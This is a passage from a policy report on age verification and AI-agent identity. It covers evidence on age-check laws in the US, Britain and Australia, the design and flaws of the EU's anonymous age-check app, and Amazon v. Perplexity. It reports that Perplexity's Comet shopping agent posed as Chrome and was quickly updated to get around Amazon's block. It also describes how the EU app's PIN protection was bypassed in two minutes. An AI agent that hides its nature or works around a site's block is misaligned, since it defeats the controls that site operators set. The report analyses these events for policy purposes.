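Half of the viewing involved no evasion by the viewers, who kept using sites that ignored the law. Of the 60 hours spent on those sites after the block, only 10 had moved there, but someone who looked only at traffic after the block might blame the law for all 60.

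Brown and colleagues inferred the 30 hours. The software recorded visits to Pornhub but not whether a VPN was running, so they assumed that nearly all the remaining visits used one. The figure is also a poor measure of how many adults refuse to identify themselves, because Pornhub blocked even adults willing to show a driving licence. Most of them were therefore responding to a closed site rather than to a request for proof.

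The panel has other weaknesses. It leaves out private browsing, and 87% of its devices were desktop computers, although Pornhub says 92% of its American visits come from mobile devices. The study followed people for only about two months after each block. It also ended before the Supreme Court upheld the Texas law in 2025, so it covers a period when sites had more reason to hope that courts would protect them. But a separate study by Agarwal and colleagues, using overall traffic data from five states with laws and ten without, also found that visitors moved to sites without checks and that total visits fell.

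Comscore does not track minors' own devices, so Brown and colleagues looked for indirect evidence of the laws' effect on minors and found two conflicting results. People aged 18 to 24 were less likely to stop viewing than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because they used VPNs more. If teenagers behave like young adults, the laws may affect them less too. But viewing on desktop computers fell more in households with children than in those without, possibly because children were using the family computer.

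### Britain's sites and adult visitors

More of the large sites comply in Britain. By June 2026, all ten of the most popular pornography sites there had age checks, as did 64 of the top 100. Ten others blocked British visitors, which left 26 showing pornography to anyone. Ofcom tracked about 21,000 adult sites using estimates from the data company Similarweb and found that total daily visitors had fallen by about a third.

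Some of those visitors went to sites without checks. Ofcom looked more closely at 58 sites, 17 of which had never introduced checks. Ten of the 17 gained visitors, and one went from nearly 10,000 a day to around 25,000. But average traffic to sites without checks stayed broadly stable, so movement to these sites can't explain most of the decline. Visitors may have spread out among smaller sites outside the sample.

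The fall of a third probably exaggerates how much people stopped watching, because Similarweb misses people who connected to a VPN before they started browsing. In the American results, time at the 25 largest sites would have appeared to fall by about 40% instead of 10% if Brown and colleagues had been unable to see VPN use. Similarweb also counts the same person once for each site they visit, so an adult who used to visit three sites and now proves his age to only one would look like two lost visitors.

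Many adults want to limit what they disclose. In an Ofcom survey of people who watch pornography online, 96% of those who had chosen not to prove their age gave a reason related to their personal data, as did 96% of those who had ways of avoiding the checks. One member of a small panel that Ofcom interviews every year said, "there's no way I'm sticking my passport details in a random website". In a survey by the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a child-protection charity, 47% of adults said they were watching less pornography since the checks began.

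However, some adults who refuse one kind of check would probably accept another that revealed less. Face-based age estimation accounted for 68% of completed checks at the pornography sites Ofcom examined, while eight in ten of the people it surveyed were uncomfortable using a credit card.

Ofcom has had some success in making sites comply. By July 2026 it had investigated the providers of 88 adult sites, and 73% of those sites had introduced checks or blocked British visitors. It had also fined seven providers up to £1.35 million each. In September Ofcom (2026) fined another provider £700,000 for having no checks and £30,000 for ignoring a request for information, after which the site introduced checks. But the number of top-100 sites with checks has fallen since January 2026, because sites without them are becoming more popular. Sites with checks may also still fail to comply. Later in September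 Ofcom (2026) opened an investigation into whether Pornhub's owner, Aylo, was meeting its duty to keep children away from pornography.

### What British children did

Ofcom has better evidence about younger children than the American researchers had. Between October 2025 and March 2026, it tracked the websites and apps that a panel of children aged 8 to 14 used on their phones, tablets and computers. In a month, 8% of them visited a pornography site. Half of these children visited only sites with age checks, and the other half visited at least one where pornography was freely available. Ofcom concluded that checks are "an effective deterrent", noting that 87% of the visits lasted less than 30 seconds.

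Short visits are weak evidence that age checks deter children, because a child looking for a site without checks would also leave quickly. One 14-year-old boy spent a 25-minute session switching between Google and 15 sites. Sites without checks are easy to find. When Ofcom tested general searches for pornography in May 2026, a third of Google's first-page results led to sites without protections.

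Comparing the same children before and after the law would be more informative, but only five children who visited pornography sites took part in both rounds of tracking. Their combined visits to Pornhub fell from 122 to eight, while four of the five visited more pornography sites than before. The checks seem to have reduced their visits to Pornhub without stopping them from looking for pornography elsewhere. There are also problems with the data. Ofcom's *Children's passive online measurement pornography services report* excludes from its totals one child who accounted for more than half of all the time spent on these sites. Ofcom also did not record whether most sites had checks until May 2026, after the tracking had finished.

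Age checks on dating apps seem to have made little difference to older teenagers' use at first. In December 2025, 12% of 15- to 17-year-olds online visited at least one of the three largest apps, the same share as in May, before the law took effect. The samples were small, with 118 teenagers in December, but those who visited an app spent between one and four hours on it that month, on average, which is too long for them to have seen only a request for proof of age. Several dating services had added no margin for error to their face-based age estimates, and two did not check that a live person was in front of the camera. The services have since begun to fix these faults.

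Some social networks guess users' ages from their behaviour. Ofcom suspects that these networks miss many children, who then have no age check to evade. The proportion of children who encounter harmful material online has not changed since the law took effect.

### Australia's ban on accounts for under-16s

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required certain social media companies to take reasonable steps to prevent children under 16 from having accounts. The eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, identified ten platforms it considered covered, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube. It told them asking users to state their age was not enough. Companies can be fined up to A$49.5 million (about US$35 million), a maximum the government plans to double, according to Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026).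 Children and parents face no penalty.

Digital Watch's *Australia reviews compliance with under-16 social media age ban* reports that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December and more than 300,000 others by March 2026. These totals don't show how many children stopped using the platforms, since a child can have accounts on several platforms and open new ones after losing them.

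eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) gives a better measure. It surveyed the same 803 children aged 10 to 15 shortly before the ban and again about three months later. The share with an account on at least one restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%, while the share who had used one in the previous four weeks fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%. The second pair of figures is easy to misread. The law restricts accounts, so a child who watches YouTube without logging in is not evading anything.

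Many of the children who kept accounts hadn't needed to evade an age check either. Half of them (50.2%) said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, and 18.2% said it had wrongly estimated how old they were. More than a third (37.1%) had given an age of 16 or over. Few reported using a VPN or getting help from a parent, perhaps because they had little need to. Children could give more than one explanation, so these groups overlap. The survey has no comparison group in a country without a ban, so it is hard to separate the law's effect from other changes over those months.

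Independent surveys found less compliance, especially among older children. *Why Bans Fail* (Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues, 2026) found that about 27% of 14- and 15-year-olds were complying in March and April. The published summaries differ on the sample, which was 507 teenagers aged 14 to 18 according to the Becker Friedman Institute and roughly 970 aged 13 to 18 according to Max Planck Society's *Social media*. By June, compliance had dropped to 6%, according to a survey of 792 teenagers by two of the researchers. Only some of these teenagers had taken part before, but compliance also fell sharply among the 93 whose answers the researchers could compare across both surveys.

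A third survey, by Barnes and colleagues in the *BMJ*, followed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17 in New South Wales. Three months after the ban began, more than 85% of those under 16 still used restricted platforms, most through their own accounts, according to Boing Boing's *Australia's social media ban not working, study finds*.

The June survey also offers an explanation for the decline. Half of the teenagers said they had left at least one banned platform and then returned when they saw that most others had stayed. On average, they would leave for good only if about two-thirds of their peers did. Of the teenagers still using the platforms, 22% said a parent, older sibling or other adult had helped them open a new account after they lost one.

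eSafety was investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube by March 2026. Evidence that children still have accounts isn't enough to prove a breach, as eSafety's *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues* explains, because the regulator must show that a platform failed to take reasonable steps. Its investigations were still under way at the end of July. In late October, EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (2026) reported that courts would hear challenges to the law in November.

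### Whether an incomplete barrier can work

Defenders of these laws don't claim that the laws stop everyone. After eSafety published its survey, the Australian government compared the ban to minimum drinking ages, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026). Teenagers still drink, but few people think shops should therefore sell them alcohol. An age limit can protect children who were only mildly curious, delay others and help parents say no.

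The American panel provides the strongest evidence that age checks can change behaviour even when people can evade them. At the sites that restricted access, about a fifth of viewing time stopped altogether, even though VPNs were easy to get. This estimate has a proper comparison group and includes people using VPNs, but it covers adults, whom the laws were not meant to keep out.

The best evidence on children is that half of the British children who visited pornography sites reached only those with age checks. Some of them presumably gave up. It is unclear how many would have seen pornography without the law, because Ofcom had so few children to compare before and after. Those who gave up were probably less determined, but deterring them is still worthwhile if the aim is to protect children who come across pornography by accident or out of passing curiosity.

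An incomplete barrier should work less well for social media than for pornography. A child who can't open a pornography site loses little if classmates still can, but a child who leaves Instagram while her friends stay loses contact with them. The drinking comparison also has a weakness, since a shop assistant can refuse a sale in person, while a child can try a social network at any hour and on any device. Still, eSafety found some change in what children considered normal, as the share who agreed that most children their age use social media fell from 85.1% to 74.0%. That shift might continue if platforms enforced the ban consistently, but the June survey suggests that it could also reverse.

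### When the visitor is software

Age checks work best against people who don't care enough to keep trying. The boy who tried 15 sites in 25 minutes was unusually persistent, but an agent could try thousands, and its operator could copy a successful method to every other agent. Identity rules for agents would therefore deter evasion much less than age checks do, at least among the operators a legislature would most want to identify.

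Ana, by contrast, wants a train ticket and will probably accept whatever identity settings come with her agent. If a clinic's website requires her name, she may stop sending the agent there, as some British adults stopped visiting pornography sites. A law could then produce a good register of cooperative operators but discourage some of their lawful activity, while people running fraudulent agents remained unregistered.

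A person avoiding an age check usually has to find another website, but an agent's operator could switch to software from a provider that ignores the law and keep visiting the same ticket seller. The seller might see no fall in traffic and have no way of knowing how much of it came from unidentified agents. Researchers would also struggle to measure this displacement, since people running fraudulent agents are unlikely to join a panel that tracks their devices. A legislature considering an identity mandate would need to ask how much of the harm comes from operators who would give up at the first obstacle.

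## The European Union's anonymous age-check app

Many of the British adults who avoid age checks do so to protect their personal data. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, has designed an app to address that concern. It lets a visitor prove to a website that she is over 18 without giving her name or date of birth. At its most private, the app also prevents the organisation that checked her passport from finding out which sites she uses. But because the website can't identify visitors, it also can't detect when an adult has lent her proof of age to someone else.

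The Commission publishes technical rules and open-source code that governments and companies can turn into their own apps, so there will not be one app for all of Europe. Governments and companies can also add the age check to the European Digital Identity Wallets, the phone-based IDs that every member state must offer by the end of 2026.

### From a passport to thirty proofs

Suppose Marta, who is 34 and lives in Madrid, installs one of these apps. She first has to prove her age to an approved issuer, which might be a bank, a post office or a public agency. The European Commission's *Operational, Security, Product, and Architecture Specifications* describes several ways to do this. Marta can log in with her national electronic ID, which sends the issuer her date of birth. She can show a document at a counter and receive a QR code and a second code to use in the app. Or she can hold her passport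 against her phone, which reads the chip and compares the photograph on it with a selfie.

In the original design, the passport route was the most private, because the phone made the comparison itself and sent the issuer no personal data. The European Commission's *Threat Model*, which sets out how people might attack or misuse the system, concedes that this version is not secure enough for real use, because the phone's owner could tamper with the result and the issuer would have no independent evidence that the phone had checked anything. A country offering this route therefore needs a server to help check the document and the face. The Commission tells issuers to discard the images as soon as they have issued the proof. An issuer that kept them would build up the kind of collection that thieves accessed at Discord.

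The issuer then sends Marta's phone a batch of digitally signed proofs. The Commission recommends thirty per batch. The only information about her in each proof is that she is over 18. The proofs last at most three months, after which she has to prove her age again.

When Marta visits a betting site, the site sends her app a request with a new random number. The app shows her which site is asking, and she approves the request with a PIN or fingerprint. The app's answer includes the random number, so anyone who intercepts the answer can't reuse it in another session. The site then checks the issuer's signature against a list of approved issuers. It doesn't contact the issuer, so Marta's bank doesn't learn that she was betting.

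### One credential or thirty

A proof of age can reveal more than whether the user is old enough. The sample proof in the European Commission's *Annex A*, the rulebook for exchanging proofs, contains a signature, a public key for the phone, a random value and several dates. None of these is a name, but the signature is unique, so it identifies the proof as a serial number would.

Suppose Marta proves her age thirty times in two months, at a wine shop, a betting site and a pornography site. If her phone presented the same credential each time, the sites could compare records and see that one anonymous adult had visited all three, a risk the blogger vrypan (2026) explains in *What's wrong with EU age verification*. They could link all 435 possible pairs of visits. Marta might not stay anonymous, because the wine shop delivers to her home and could match her name and address to the credential.

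With single-use proofs, the phone presents a different signature each time and then deletes it. When the sites compare their records, they find no matches, so the number of linked pairs falls from 435 to zero.

This works only if nothing else in the batch lets the sites link Marta's proofs. Each proof needs its own phone key, because a repeated key would be as recognisable as a repeated signature. The sites could also group her thirty proofs by signing time if no one else's proofs shared it. The sample proof records its time to the second (08:45:29 on 20 June 2025), so the Commission wants issuers to put the same hour, minute and second on every proof.

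Thirty proofs give Marta much less protection from the issuer, which knows who she is and created all thirty signatures. If the issuer keeps copies and the betting site hands over the signatures it received, the issuer can match them to her. The digital-rights network EDRi argues in *Why the EU age-verification tool does not solve privacy concerns* that batches make tracking harder but not impossible. The Commission accepts this but rates the remaining risk as low, because the issuer would have to break its rules and the site would have to cooperate. That is reassuring if the threat is a rogue bank employee, but less so if a government orders issuers to start keeping copies.

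### What a zero-knowledge proof adds

A zero-knowledge proof solves this problem by keeping the signature on Marta's phone. The phone runs a calculation, called a circuit, on the signed credential. The circuit returns "true" only if an approved issuer signed the credential, the credential states that its holder is over 18, it has not expired, and the phone controls the key named in it. The phone then sends the site a mathematical proof that the circuit returned "true", without sending the credential. Two proofs made from the same credential share no recognisable pattern, so the site receives nothing the issuer could match to its records.

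The table shows what each party could learn from the proofs in Marta's thirty visits.

| Who is looking | One reused credential | Thirty single-use proofs | Zero-knowledge proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One site | Which visits to it came from the same adult | Only that each visitor is over 18 | Only that each visitor is over 18 |
| Several sites together | That one adult made all thirty visits | No link between the visits | No link between the visits |
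| The issuer alone | That Marta enrolled | That Marta enrolled | That Marta enrolled |
| The issuer and a site together | Marta's name for every visit to that site | Marta's name, if the issuer kept copies | No link to Marta |

The Commission's earlier specification only recommended zero-knowledge proofs, and EDRi criticised it for not requiring them. When the Commission declared the app ready in April 2026, zero-knowledge proofs worked on Android but not yet on iPhones, whose users would get batches of single-use proofs instead, according to Biometric Update's *Breaking down the European Commission's white label age verification app*. A revision announced in August on the project's technical website, the European Commission's *EU Age Verification Blueprint*, made zero-knowledge proofs mandatory but allowed plain proofs on devices that can't produce them. That answers much of EDRi's complaint,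 but people with older phones may still have to trust the issuer to behave well.

The cryptography is fairly new, but the security firm Trail of Bits, the non-profit ISRG and a panel of academics reviewed it in 2025, and its developers fixed the problems the reviewers found. If someone later discovers a serious flaw, sites can switch to the plain proofs.

Even a perfect proof can't hide what a site learns in other ways. The betting site still sees Marta's IP address, and it knows her name if she has an account and pays by card. A plain proof also shows which issuer signed it, which usually reveals her country. EDRi also worries about the Commission's recommendation that issuers provide the app, because an organisation that does both could more easily observe when people use their proofs.

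### Thirty teenagers and one adult

Suppose Marta lends her proofs to thirty teenagers, who make those thirty visits instead of her. If her phone reused one credential, a site could detect the repeated signature and block it. With unlinkable proofs, the visits appear to come from thirty unrelated adults. The site can't connect one visit to another, which is why it can't track Marta or detect the lending.

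The European Commission describes several ways to lend a proof of age. An adult can scan a QR code on a teenager's screen and approve the check. She can also enrol in her own name on the teenager's phone. The teenager then chooses the PIN and doesn't need her again. If her country's electronic ID doesn't require a face match, she can enrol remotely by sharing her login details. The Commission also foresees "attestation as a service", in which a business pays adults to enrol on other people's phones. It rates the remaining risk from lending as medium, the highest rating it gives to any threat to the system. Matching the user's face to the enrolled adult at every check would stop much of the lending, but the Commission rejected it as too invasive for a yes-or-no question about age.

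**Binding a proof to a device** makes it harder to copy. The phone keeps a secret key in a secure chip designed never to release it, and the proof includes the matching public key. To answer a site, the phone has to sign the site's random number with the secret key, so a copy of the proof is useless on another phone. The Commission requires apps to use such a chip when the phone has one. It allows older phones without one because it thought that excluding their owners would be worse than the extra risk. Issuers must also check that requests for proofs come from a genuine copy of the app, so that nobody can collect proofs with a modified version.

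These checks could exclude people who have chosen open-source phones. The Commission gives Google's Play Integrity and Apple's App Attest as examples of tools a developer might use to show that an app and the phone it runs on are genuine. A phone running Linux or a modified version of Android may fail such a check even if its owner is an adult. *EU Age Verification Project Mandates Hardware-Bound Attestation*, a forum post by anon90632643 (2026), quotes one of the project's maintainers as replying that this kind of attestation "is a requirement of this project", though the project did invite proposals for alternatives. But Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had promised in April that the app "works on any device". People who avoid Google and Apple for privacy reasons are also among those most likely to want an anonymous age check.

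Binding also doesn't stop an adult from handing over her phone or setting up a teenager's. For QR codes, the standard method checks that the phone and the browser are near each other, which prevents a stranger in another city from approving the request but still allows an adult in the same room to approve it.

**Rate limits** make it harder to run a business lending proofs. If an issuer allowed Marta three batches every three months, she could supply ninety plain proofs in that time. The issuer has to record how often she enrolls to enforce the limit, and it may need to look for one person enrolling on many phones to spot a paid lender. Marta has less privacy from the issuer as a result, but the issuer still doesn't learn where she uses the proofs. If her bank and her post office both issue proofs, they would also have to share records to stop her from getting three batches from each.

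Zero-knowledge proofs weaken this limit, because a phone can make any number of them from one credential. The app could delete the credential after each use, as it does with plain proofs, but a modified app could skip that step. A site could notice if it received the same plain proof twice, but neither the site nor the issuer would see that hundreds of zero-knowledge proofs came from one credential.

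**A separate pseudonym for each site** would let a site notice repeated use. PSDP's *Age verification*, a vendor's demonstration, adds such a code to an unlinkable proof. Marta's phone would give the betting site the same code on every visit and the wine shop a different one. The two sites still couldn't match their records, but the betting site could see that thirty new accounts all relied on the same adult's proof of age.

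In return, Marta would lose her anonymity between visits to the same site. A pornography site could assemble a history of everything she watched there, even if she cleared her cookies, and a single card payment would attach her name to it. The code would also have to stay the same when she enrolled again or changed phones, or a lender could get a new one every time. It would therefore have to be derived from something permanent about her, whereas the EU's proofs deliberately contain no identifier. The European Commission does suggest that a site could let visitors log in under a pseudonym after an age check, but if visitors choose their own pseudonyms, one adult can create thirty.

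### The two-minute bypass

On 15 April 2026 von der Leyen announced that the app was technically ready. The next day Paul Moore, a British security consultant, posted a recording of himself bypassing its protections in under two minutes. The project's code repository carried a warning that the software was not suitable for real-world use, according to SOFX's *EU Declared Age App “Ready” While GitHub Flagged it Unfit* (2026).

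Moore had deleted two values from a settings file that the phone's user could edit. The same file controlled the PIN's encryption, the count of failed attempts and whether the app asked for a fingerprint or face scan, according to *The EU's Age Verification App Was Hacked in Two Minutes* (Zukas, 2026), a post on a VPN company's blog. *EU Children Kicked Off Social Media* (Viterbi Conversations in Ethics) reports that Baptiste Robert, a French security researcher, and Olivier Blazy, a cryptographer, backed up Moore's findings. Blazy gave the example of a nephew who takes an adult's phone, unlocks the app and proves he is over 18.

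The flaws were in the app, not the cryptography. Moore did not forge an issuer's signature or link anyone's visits to different sites. But the proof contains nothing about Marta that a site could compare with the person holding the phone, so the PIN or fingerprint is the main check that this person is Marta. Without it, anyone who picks up the phone can use her proofs, with or without her permission.

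The Commission described the release as a demo, but Moore and Blazy said they had tested the latest version of the code. The developers released a fix the next day, according to Zukas. The Commission reports in its later threat model that penetration testers confirmed the app now imposes increasing delays after wrong PINs. It also lists 15 duties for whoever deploys the system, including protecting the app against tampering, and it rates the risks on the assumption that deployers will fulfill these duties. A country that adapts the code carelessly could therefore bring back some of the weaknesses that researchers found in April.

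TechRadar's *First your age, next your identity* reports that Moore later used the AI model Claude to build two browser extensions in minutes, one of which imitated the Android app. He doesn't dispute that the design protects privacy, but he argues that an age check can't be trusted once it no longer shows whose age it is. He dismisses the recent security improvements as "security theater". The August rule that issuers must check for a genuine app is aimed at such imitations. His broader argument holds for people who willingly lend their proof of age, but adding a name would not necessarily stop them, since South Koreans could get around their real-name law by borrowing an identity. A name would mainly make it easier to find the lender afterwards.

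### Seven pilots and a deadline

The European Commission's *EU Age Verification Solution* gives the end of 2026 as the expected date for EU-wide availability of the app. In November, the Commission's project website, *EU Age Verification Blueprint*, still listed Cyprus, Denmark, France, Greece, Ireland, Italy and Spain as piloting it, and had just added instructions for testing with the Danish and French versions. Other countries are working on their versions, but with seven pilots so close to the deadline, the app looks unlikely to be available in all 27 member states by January. Biometric Update's *EU recommends white label age verification app but member states are wary* also notes growing doubt that most governments will deliver the digital wallets on time.

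Demand for the app could grow quickly. On 17 September 2026 the Commission proposed a Kids Act that would ban children under 13 from social media and require parental supervision of accounts until 15. Platforms that broke the rules could face fines of up to 6% of global turnover, according to Reuters' *How the EU's age-verification app for children would work* (2026). *EU Commission proposes broad scope for tiered age assurance* (Burt, 2026) reports that the Act would also bring age checks to app stores, games and AI services. The member states and the European Parliament still have to approve the proposal. The app's designers have so far concentrated on proving that someone is over 18, and a lower age limit would require reliable ways to enrol teenagers.

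Some national versions may be less private than others. The European Commission's *The EU approach to age verification* rules out changes to the privacy features when countries customise its app. But EDRi reports that several governments don't intend to follow the Commission's specifications at all, and that the Danish app contains proprietary code, which outsiders can't inspect. An anonymous age check would also be of little use if people had to give their legal identity anyway, which EDRi says Belgium is considering for social media and Austria for video platforms.

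### Lending a proof to software

The Commission tolerates some lending because lending takes effort. An adult has to approve each check or set up a teenager's phone, and repeat the enrolment every three months, so one adult can help only a few people. Software removes much of that effort. Suppose a ticket seller accepted an anonymous proof that a real person was responsible for each agent and allowed each person four seats. If one person lent her proof to 10,000 agents, the seller would see 10,000 unrelated customers and might sell them 40,000 seats. The person behind the agents might need to pay only one stranger to enrol, whereas a business serving teenagers has to pay for an enrolment on every phone.

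A separate pseudonym for each site would therefore be more useful for agents than for age checks. The seller could count all 10,000 agents as one customer without learning the customer's name. Ana would lose little if the seller recognised her from one purchase to the next, but more if a clinic's website could connect every question her agent asked about an illness.

Device binding is harder to apply because Ana's agent may run in a data centre while her phone is in her pocket. If she has to approve every proof with her fingerprint, nobody can easily use her credential thousands of times, but the agent can't buy a ticket while she sleeps. If the agent can use the key without her, whoever takes control of the agent can use it too.

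The EU's system does not require a way to cancel an individual proof before it expires. The Commission accepts this because a proof of age does not involve "identity, money, or legal signatures", and it advises anyone protecting something more valuable to add a way to cancel proofs. If an agent can spend Ana's money, there must be a way to cancel its proofs before they expire.

Lending is easier to manage for agents in one respect, though, because Ana has no reason to hide that her agent is acting for her, whereas an adult who helps a 15-year-old past an age check does. She could give the agent a delegation credential and cancel the credential when the job was done. But someone who rented out their own proof to 10,000 agents would have no reason to disclose this, and a seller that accepted unlinkable proofs couldn't tell that they all came from the same person.

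## Amazon v. Perplexity: whether a shopping agent must announce itself

*Amazon v. Perplexity* concerns Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity with an assistant that can buy things on Amazon. Perplexity declined to label the assistant's visits. Amazon already knew its customers' names and addresses, but could not tell whether a customer or software was doing the shopping. Of the four levels of agent identity, Amazon had level 4, the operator's name, and wanted level 1, disclosure that the visitor was software.

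The ruling of 4 August 2026 was the first by a federal appeals court on how the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal anti-hacking law, applies to agents like Comet, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). Perplexity won, but mainly because of how Comet is built.

### How Comet shops

Suppose Ana asks Comet to find her a kettle on Amazon for under $40. Comet is a browser that runs on her laptop, where it requests a page from Amazon and displays it. The browser's built-in assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers, where an AI model works out the next step. The servers send back an instruction, such as to open the second result, and the browser carries it out. This repeats until the assistant has bought the kettle.

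Amazon's computers communicate only with Ana's laptop. EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which Mozilla and three other groups joined in support of Perplexity, adds that Comet never sends her password to Perplexity's servers. After she logs in, Amazon gives her browser a cookie, a string of characters that identifies her on later visits. Comet stores the cookie and sends it back as Chrome would, so Amazon sees the assistant's requests as coming from Ana's account.

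A browser identifies itself with a user-agent string, a line of text in each request that gives the browser's name and version. Comet sent the same string as Chrome. Amazon wanted a string that showed when a customer had turned on the assistant, which would also have let Amazon block the assistant.

Amazon called this disguise, but browsers commonly imitate each other. Chrome's own string contains the names Mozilla, AppleWebKit and Safari. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, a blog post by a former Mozilla employee, explains that websites often withhold features from browsers they don't recognise, so new browsers copy established ones. That is a good reason for Comet to have launched with Chrome's string, but a weaker one for hiding the assistant after Amazon had asked Perplexity to identify it.

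The string is also self-reported, and the browser's maker can change it at will. Amazon says it blocked the assistant in August 2025 and that Perplexity released a new version within 24 hours to get around the block (Kaba, 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*). A cryptographic signature would stop other software from posing as Comet, but Perplexity could still have Comet identify itself as Chrome.

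### From a warning letter to an injunction

Kaba, Amazon's lawyer, sent that letter on 31 October 2025, demanding that Perplexity identify its agents and respect Amazon's decisions about them. Amazon sued four days later, accusing Perplexity of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for someone, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025).

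On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney, a federal trial judge in California, granted a preliminary injunction barring Perplexity's assistant from Amazon's password-protected accounts. She found that Perplexity probably had permission from its users, but not from Amazon, to enter those accounts. Her approach followed *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a case about a company that collected people's social media accounts in one place. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the Ninth Circuit held in that case that a platform can revoke a third party's access even if users have shared their passwords. A company that keeps accessing the accounts after a cease-and-desist letter then breaks the law.

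The ban never took effect because the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, paused it on 17 March, the day it was due to begin (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026). At the June hearing, one judge worried about "unintended consequences" from upholding the ban, since Amazon was relying on a decades-old law (Riley, *9th Circ. Fears Unknowns In Amazon's Fight With Perplexity AI*, 2026).

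### "A tool, not a person"

To win under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information and caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year. The three-judge panel, in an opinion by Judge Milan Smith, decided the appeal on the meaning of "accessed". In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court had read the word to mean entering a computer system or a part of one.

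Smith first asked whether the assistant itself could be the one accessing a computer under the statute, which punishes "whoever" does so. He took "whoever" to mean a person, and wrote that the assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

This step did not decide the case, because the legal definition of "whoever" includes companies. If the assistant is a tool, either Ana or Perplexity could be the person using it. Smith chose Ana, reasoning that Perplexity received screenshots and returned instructions, which did not by themselves amount to entering Amazon's servers. He distinguished *Power Ventures* partly because that company had caused messages to go out on Facebook without passing through a user's machine. The court in that case had also spent most of its opinion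 on authorisation and had assumed access.

Smith had a second reason to read the statute narrowly. The CFAA is a criminal law as well as a basis for lawsuits, and under the rule of lenity, courts resolve real ambiguity in criminal laws against liability. If Perplexity were violating the CFAA, Ana might be guilty of helping it. He doubted that Congress had meant to make people criminals for shopping with an AI assistant.

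The argument is less convincing for Amazon's claim under California's computer-crime law. That law also covers people who cause someone else's computer to be accessed, and it defines access to include causing input to a computer. Ana chooses the task, but Perplexity's servers choose many of the clicks, so Ana and Perplexity both seem to cause the input. Smith held that this claim failed for the same reason as the federal one, because the user was still the person accessing Amazon or causing the access.

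The panel also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) reports that the judges considered the alleged damage to the shopping experience abstract, since customers who chose the assistant would blame the assistant for a bad purchase. They also found the evidence of security risks limited. They lifted the injunction and sent the case back to the trial court.

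On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling. Amazon argued that it had weakened site owners' ability to set terms for "potentially destructive AI agents", according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* (2026). The court denied the request on 10 September and left the ruling in place (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026)).

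### Claims that survive

Smith wrote that the panel did "not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI". It decided only whether Amazon would probably win on the question of access under the two computer-crime laws, based on the evidence so far. The case could still end differently after a trial.

He added in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. The law firm Ropes & Gray lists breach of contract, unfair competition and trespass to chattels (interfering with someone's property) as claims websites might bring. These can succeed where an anti-hacking claim fails. The Ninth Circuit thought the data company hiQ probably had not violated the CFAA by copying public LinkedIn profiles. But a trial judge later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

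Amazon could most easily bring a contract claim against Ana, who agreed to its terms when she opened her account. It would probably rather close a customer's account than sue over a small purchase, but even the threat of closure could deter people from using an assistant.

An older case suggests another way to hold the provider liable. In 2007 Ticketmaster won on several legal theories against RMG, a company whose software helped brokers buy scarce concert tickets. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and commented on the ruling alongside McCarthy, believes RMG also relayed brokers' requests through many internet addresses to make them harder for Ticketmaster to block. He thinks courts may now have to look closely at how much a provider does for its users, and that it will be hard to predict how much makes the provider liable.

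### If the browser ran in a data centre

Many agents don't run on the user's machine. Suppose Ana switches to a service whose browser runs on the provider's server. She gives the same instruction and gets the same kettle, but the provider's computer now contacts Amazon directly. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* warns that this design, or one that gives the provider more control over the agent, might mean that the provider, rather than the user, accesses the site.

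The provider could still argue that Ana is the one visiting Amazon, on a rented computer. Goldman compares the question to a copyright case about a cable company that stored recordings for customers on its own equipment. The court decided that the customers made the copies, because they pressed the button. A judge could apply the same reasoning to Ana. But *Power Ventures* is a closer precedent and binds courts in the Ninth Circuit, so the provider would be taking a real risk.

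Perplexity's earlier shopping service would be even harder to describe as a tool that customers used themselves. According to Kaba's letter, in 2024 a feature called "Buy with Pro" placed customers' orders through a small number of Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed, instead of the customers' own. Kaba says customers could have trouble returning goods. Amazon says Perplexity agreed to stop and to keep agents out of the store until the companies reached terms.

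Where the browser runs is a reasonable test of who entered a computer system, but it has little to do with why a shop might want an agent to identify itself. An agent can misread a request or load advertisements nobody looks at whether it runs on a laptop or in a data centre. The ruling gives companies a legal reason to route their agents through customers' devices, where websites will find it harder to tell them from people.

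### What Amazon would do with a label

Amazon compares agents to food-delivery apps and online travel agencies, which it says operate openly and respect a restaurant's or airline's decision not to take part. Its more specific arguments are about security and advertising.

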